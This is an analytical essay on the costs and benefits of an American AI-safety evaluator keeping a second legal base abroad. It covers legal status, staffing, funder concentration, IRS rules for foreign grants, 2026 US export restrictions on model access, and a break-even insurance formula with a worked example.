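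## What a second base abroad protects, and when it is worth its cost

If an American evaluator lost its bank account, it would need somewhere else to hold money, staff who could keep working, donors who could still fund them, and models to test. A base abroad can provide some of these, but how much it helps depends largely on who controls it and whether the group set it up before the trouble began.

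### Legal home and staff

A second entity abroad gives an organization the most protection against losing its legal status at home. Suppose an American evaluator has a British sister charity with its own directors, bank account and six months of reserves. If the IRS revoked the American charity's tax exemption, the British charity would keep its status and its money. It could employ people and sign contracts in Britain while the American charity fought the decision in court.

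Who controls a foreign organization matters as much as where it is registered, because a US court can reach a foreign subsidiary through its American parent. A structure like GovAI's, in which an American charity controls the British company, therefore protects less than two charities that merely cooperate. The drawback of separation is that the foreign directors can act against the American charity's wishes. They might spend the reserves on British projects or decline to work with a group under investigation.

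The group also has to move the money early, because sending most of its reserves abroad after an audit had begun would look like concealment. A US charity can pay for charitable work abroad, but it has to track how the recipient uses the money, so it can't simply store its reserves with a friendly organization in London.

A foreign office helps most with staff who have not yet reached the United States. A researcher who cannot get a US visa can start in London, as some MATS fellows do. It helps less with people already in Berkeley, many of whom would need a British visa too. British employers need a licence before they can sponsor skilled workers, so a group that already had one could save several weeks. Some staff would not move, for reasons people gave MIRI in 2021, such as a partner's job.

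### Where the money comes from

Opening a base abroad does not bring new donors, and most of the field's private money is American. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists 11 grantmakers. The largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave nearly three-quarters of the group's total in 2025 and is expected to give about 56% of the roughly $1.8 billion expected from all 11 in 2026.

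| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, US |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Major donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI, US |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit |
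| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt, US |

Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences make up about 71% of the 2026 total. The American share is probably higher, because some donors to Longview and the smaller funds are likely to be American too. The figures are rough. Many are the compilers' best guesses, some money may be counted twice, and the Longview forecast doubles its first-half figure. The list also leaves out government funding, such as Britain's for AISI.

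Coefficient Giving's share of funding is falling, but the biggest new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, is also American. The foundation's wealth comes from a company that evaluators test, so a group that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, might have to refuse the foundation's money too.

Foreign groups can raise money from the same donors as American ones. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance welcomed applications from organizations worldwide, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of Apollo's early work in London. A foreign base is therefore easy to fund in ordinary times, but both offices then depend on the same source. If the Justice Department or the IRS acted against the donor, both would suffer.

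The White House reportedly considered a ban on overseas grants, which would hurt a group's foreign base more than its American one. A London office would then add to the group's political risk.

### What a US foundation must do to fund a foreign group

Even without a ban, giving American money to a foreign group is more complicated than giving it to an American one. The tax code regulates private foundations, which usually depend on one family or a few donors, more strictly than other charities. They must pay out a minimum amount each year, and they owe a tax on grants that break the rules. Grants to an ordinary American public charity rarely cause difficulty. For grants to a foreign recipient, the IRS describes four possible situations.

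The simplest case is when the IRS has recognized the foreign group as a public charity. The foundation then only has to document that status and the payment. Otherwise, the foundation can get an "equivalency determination", which is written advice from a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax practitioner that the group would count as a public charity under American rules. The foundation can generally rely on that advice for two consecutive tax periods.

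Otherwise, the foundation has to exercise "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, this can include an inquiry before the grant and written commitments from the foreign group. The foundation must make sure the group spends the money only on the agreed purpose, collect full reports and pass details to the IRS. The group also has to accept the limits on an American private foundation's own spending, including a general bar on lobbying, which could be awkward for a policy institute.

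A grant that fits none of these descriptions is a "taxable expenditure". The foundation owes tax on it, and so does any manager who knowingly approved it. The foundation may also have to recover the money or stop further payments to the group.

Neither of the two middle routes is easy. Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* notes that grantmakers often choose expenditure responsibility because an equivalency determination can take a long time and requires a lot of information at the start. But under expenditure responsibility, the recipient has to keep reporting until it has spent the whole grant, which may take several years. A large, experienced funder can manage this for a small London group, but a family foundation that has never made a foreign grant may not bother.

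IRS recognition is the easiest route for funding a British charity, but it offers the least protection because the IRS can take it away. An equivalency determination is less exposed because it rests on a private adviser's opinion. None of the routes hides the second entity, because foundations list their grant recipients on a yearly return, and the IRS tells its auditors to review that list for foreign addresses.

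### The directive of June 2026

A foreign base protects an evaluator's access to models least. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. An evaluator with offices in Berkeley and London would have lost access in both that evening.

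The way the government loosened the rule matters more for anyone choosing a legal home. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies among these partners. So a French engineer at an approved American company regained access, while one at a London company still had to wait.

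The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, so the American advantage lasted only four days. A Berkeley nonprofit might not have been on the list either, since Anthropic described the approved users as organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But the exemption depended on the user's employer and favoured American ones, so a group that had moved its legal home to Britain for safety would have been worse off than one that had stayed.

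The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, as opposed to its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. If the government wins, a London evaluator could need an American licence for each restricted model it tests, even if no copy leaves the United States.

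A government defeat in court would not remove the pressure on the companies. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's review of new models before release as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of export controls. An American company that wants to launch on time has good reason to do what officials ask, including keeping a foreign tester out.

### Why the companies will probably stay

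Evaluators could avoid this problem if the AI companies moved abroad too. But Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) argues that the US government could stop such a move and probably would. It was written after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, because the government could still exert control through any American data centres it rented. The president can block most of this without Congress. Export regulations that he can change by order already cover AI chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even without a sale. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets him freeze assets or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary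 threat" from abroad. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

It would be close to impossible for a frontier AI company to leave the United States in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but the company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. If it abandoned its American assets, it could no longer compete. The main cloud providers have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the US government could threaten foreign chipmakers' supply of American equipment unless they refused the company's new orders. Any bank that wants to do business in America would have to turn the company away.

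Whether a president would use these powers is a matter of judgement. The author expects broad support for using them, since the White House called AI dominance a national security imperative in its 2025 AI Action Plan and both parties have backed limits on chip sales. The author also expects the government to act even if the company were moving to an allied country. The companies therefore cannot fend off regulation by credibly threatening to leave.

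A LessWrong reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* asked how its argument fits with the administration's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China. The author accepted this as a small sign of leniency, but replied that chip sales earn money for American firms, while a company's departure would give up part of the country's lead for little in return. Another reader doubted that export rules covered model weights. That doubt matters less since the June directive, in which the Commerce Department claimed power over access to the models themselves.

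Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, mainly from economics. About a million of Amazon's AI chips were due to come online for Anthropic at a single project, while all of Europe's public supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and if it had moved, it would have had to start again on a weaker stock market. So the case for the companies staying doesn't rest only on a guess about what a president would do.

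An evaluator could leave much more easily. It employs a few dozen people and owns few chips, and its departure would not embarrass a president. But the companies it tests would stay behind, and every restricted model would be across a border. Moving would reduce the evaluator's exposure to the IRS but increase its exposure to export controls.

After the move, researchers could still study models on general release and "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some open models are closing in on the best closed ones in cybersecurity tests. Researchers could also keep researching testing methods and advising governments. But an evaluator that mainly tests unreleased models would lose most of its purpose.

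### Could foreign offices or governments supply access?

Leicht thinks allied countries can improve their position even though the companies won't leave. If a company builds data centres in France, the French government has something to bargain with, because the company could lose the use of them if it breached a contract by no longer supplying its newest model. The same reasoning applies to research staff and intellectual property. An evaluator in Paris could benefit if the contract included access for independent testers.

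This is the best reason to think a foreign base could protect access, but it describes a future arrangement. Leicht warns that a company could have a large presence abroad and still do its most important work in America, and he notes that the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" will not operate before 2028. Google DeepMind in London comes closest to what he wants, but its parent is American and must obey US export controls.

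Foreign governments can already demand access to models in some cases. RUSI says the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts to run its evaluations, so a European evaluator might gain access to a model that way. But RUSI also says companies are reluctant to open up to the AI Office because it is a regulator. If the US forbade access that the EU required, a company would probably withdraw the model from Europe rather than break American law.

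Events in 2026 suggest that a friendly government cannot guarantee access to models. Britain's AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before the 1 September launch, while similar American organizations did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, also reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier, so access depended on the company as well as the government. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes had asked Washington for earlier warning of such restrictions at a July meeting in Seoul.

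Joining American projects did not guarantee access to the best models either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU and several European governments had joined a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains while the White House was restricting their access to those models.

There are also reasons to expect such gaps to be short. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence America would need in a crisis. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the companies restored AISI's access in September after 17 days. An evaluator can survive a gap of three weeks. The harm is greater when the gap falls just before a launch, because test results that arrive after the release can't change it.

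### The break-even rule

A group can compare the cost of a foreign base with the losses that it would prevent. As insurance, the base is worth having when

p × (1 − q) × s × L > C

Here p is the chance that a political shock hits the group at home in a given year, and L is what the group would lose if it had no second base. The base saves a share s of that loss, but only if the shock doesn't hit it too. The chance that the same shock hits both places is q, so the base escapes with probability 1 − q. C is the yearly cost of the base, minus any other benefits it brings.

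For a hypothetical American evaluator, let L be $12 million, about what GovAI spent in 2025. How this compares with METR's spending is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put METR's yearly budget at $5 million and Apollo's at $15 million, but METR's is probably higher now, given its staff size and advertised salaries.

The share saved, s, depends on which parts of the organization the shock damages. The evaluator might break it down like this.

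| What the shock damages | Loss | Share the base saves | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status and reserves | $2 million | 75% | $1.5 million |
| Staff and their time | $3 million | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Grants | $4 million | 15% | $0.6 million |
| Access to models | $3 million | 0% | None |
| Total | $12 million | 30% | $3.6 million |

So s is 0.3. If q is 0.2, the base saves an average of $2.88 million each time a shock occurs. With a yearly chance of 5%, the insurance is worth $144,000 a year, less than half its $300,000 cost. At 15% it is worth $432,000, so the evaluator should buy it. It breaks even when p is $300,000 divided by $2.88 million, or about 10.4%.

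Nobody has a good estimate of p for an AI safety group, but the rule is still useful because it narrows a vague worry to whether the yearly chance of a serious shock is above or below about one in ten. An evaluator might reasonably put that chance lower than a group that helps immigrants would, given where the administration has directed its investigations so far.

People are likely to underestimate q, because governments often make similar changes at the same time. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut foreign aid deeply. Council on Foundations' *Community Philanthropy Update* reports that official aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and that governments from East Africa to Latin America were passing laws against foreign funding. A charity that had spread its work across several donor countries would have been less protected than it expected.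 If q is 0.6 in the example, the break-even chance doubles to about 21%.

Export controls push q even higher. Suppose a rule like the June directive has a 30% chance of returning in any year, with the same L and s, but q is 0.95 because it would hit both offices. The insurance is then worth only $54,000. Insurance against a tax shock with a 5% chance and a q of 0.2 is worth more than twice as much, although the shock is one-sixth as likely. The evaluator should calculate the value for each kind of shock separately and add up the results, without counting any loss twice. If both offices rely on Coefficient Giving, that dependence should be counted in q or in s, but not in both.

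Under the rule, a $12 million loss counts as exactly 12 times as bad as a $1 million loss. That isn't true for a small nonprofit, because a large enough loss would close it for good. Such a group might sensibly pay somewhat more than the rule allows, as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back.

### When the office pays for itself

The cost, C, varies more than anything else in the rule. A company with no staff needs accountants, a lawyer, directors and some of the founders' attention, and it has no benefit until something goes wrong. A staffed office costs more in total but also produces research.

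Suppose the evaluator's foreign office adds $300,000 a year in rent, administration and legal fees, but lets the group hire researchers who could not or would not move to California, each worth $100,000 a year more to the group than she costs. With one such researcher, C falls to $200,000 and the break-even chance of a shock falls to 6.9%. With two, the chance falls to 3.5%. With three, C is zero and any chance of a shock justifies the office. With four, the office is worth opening even if the group faces no political risk.

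A London office helps with hiring only if it brings in researchers the group would otherwise have missed, so someone who would happily have moved to Berkeley doesn't count. Splitting a small team between time zones also has drawbacks. Visa rules can be decisive, since hiring someone in London would avoid the $100,000 H-1B charge if the courts restored it.

An office opened to find talent may give little legal protection, because legal trouble for the parent also affects its branches. Turning the office into a separate charity with its own directors and bank account costs much less than opening it did. If the conversion adds $40,000 a year and the rest of the example stays the same, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of a shock exceeds about 1.4%.
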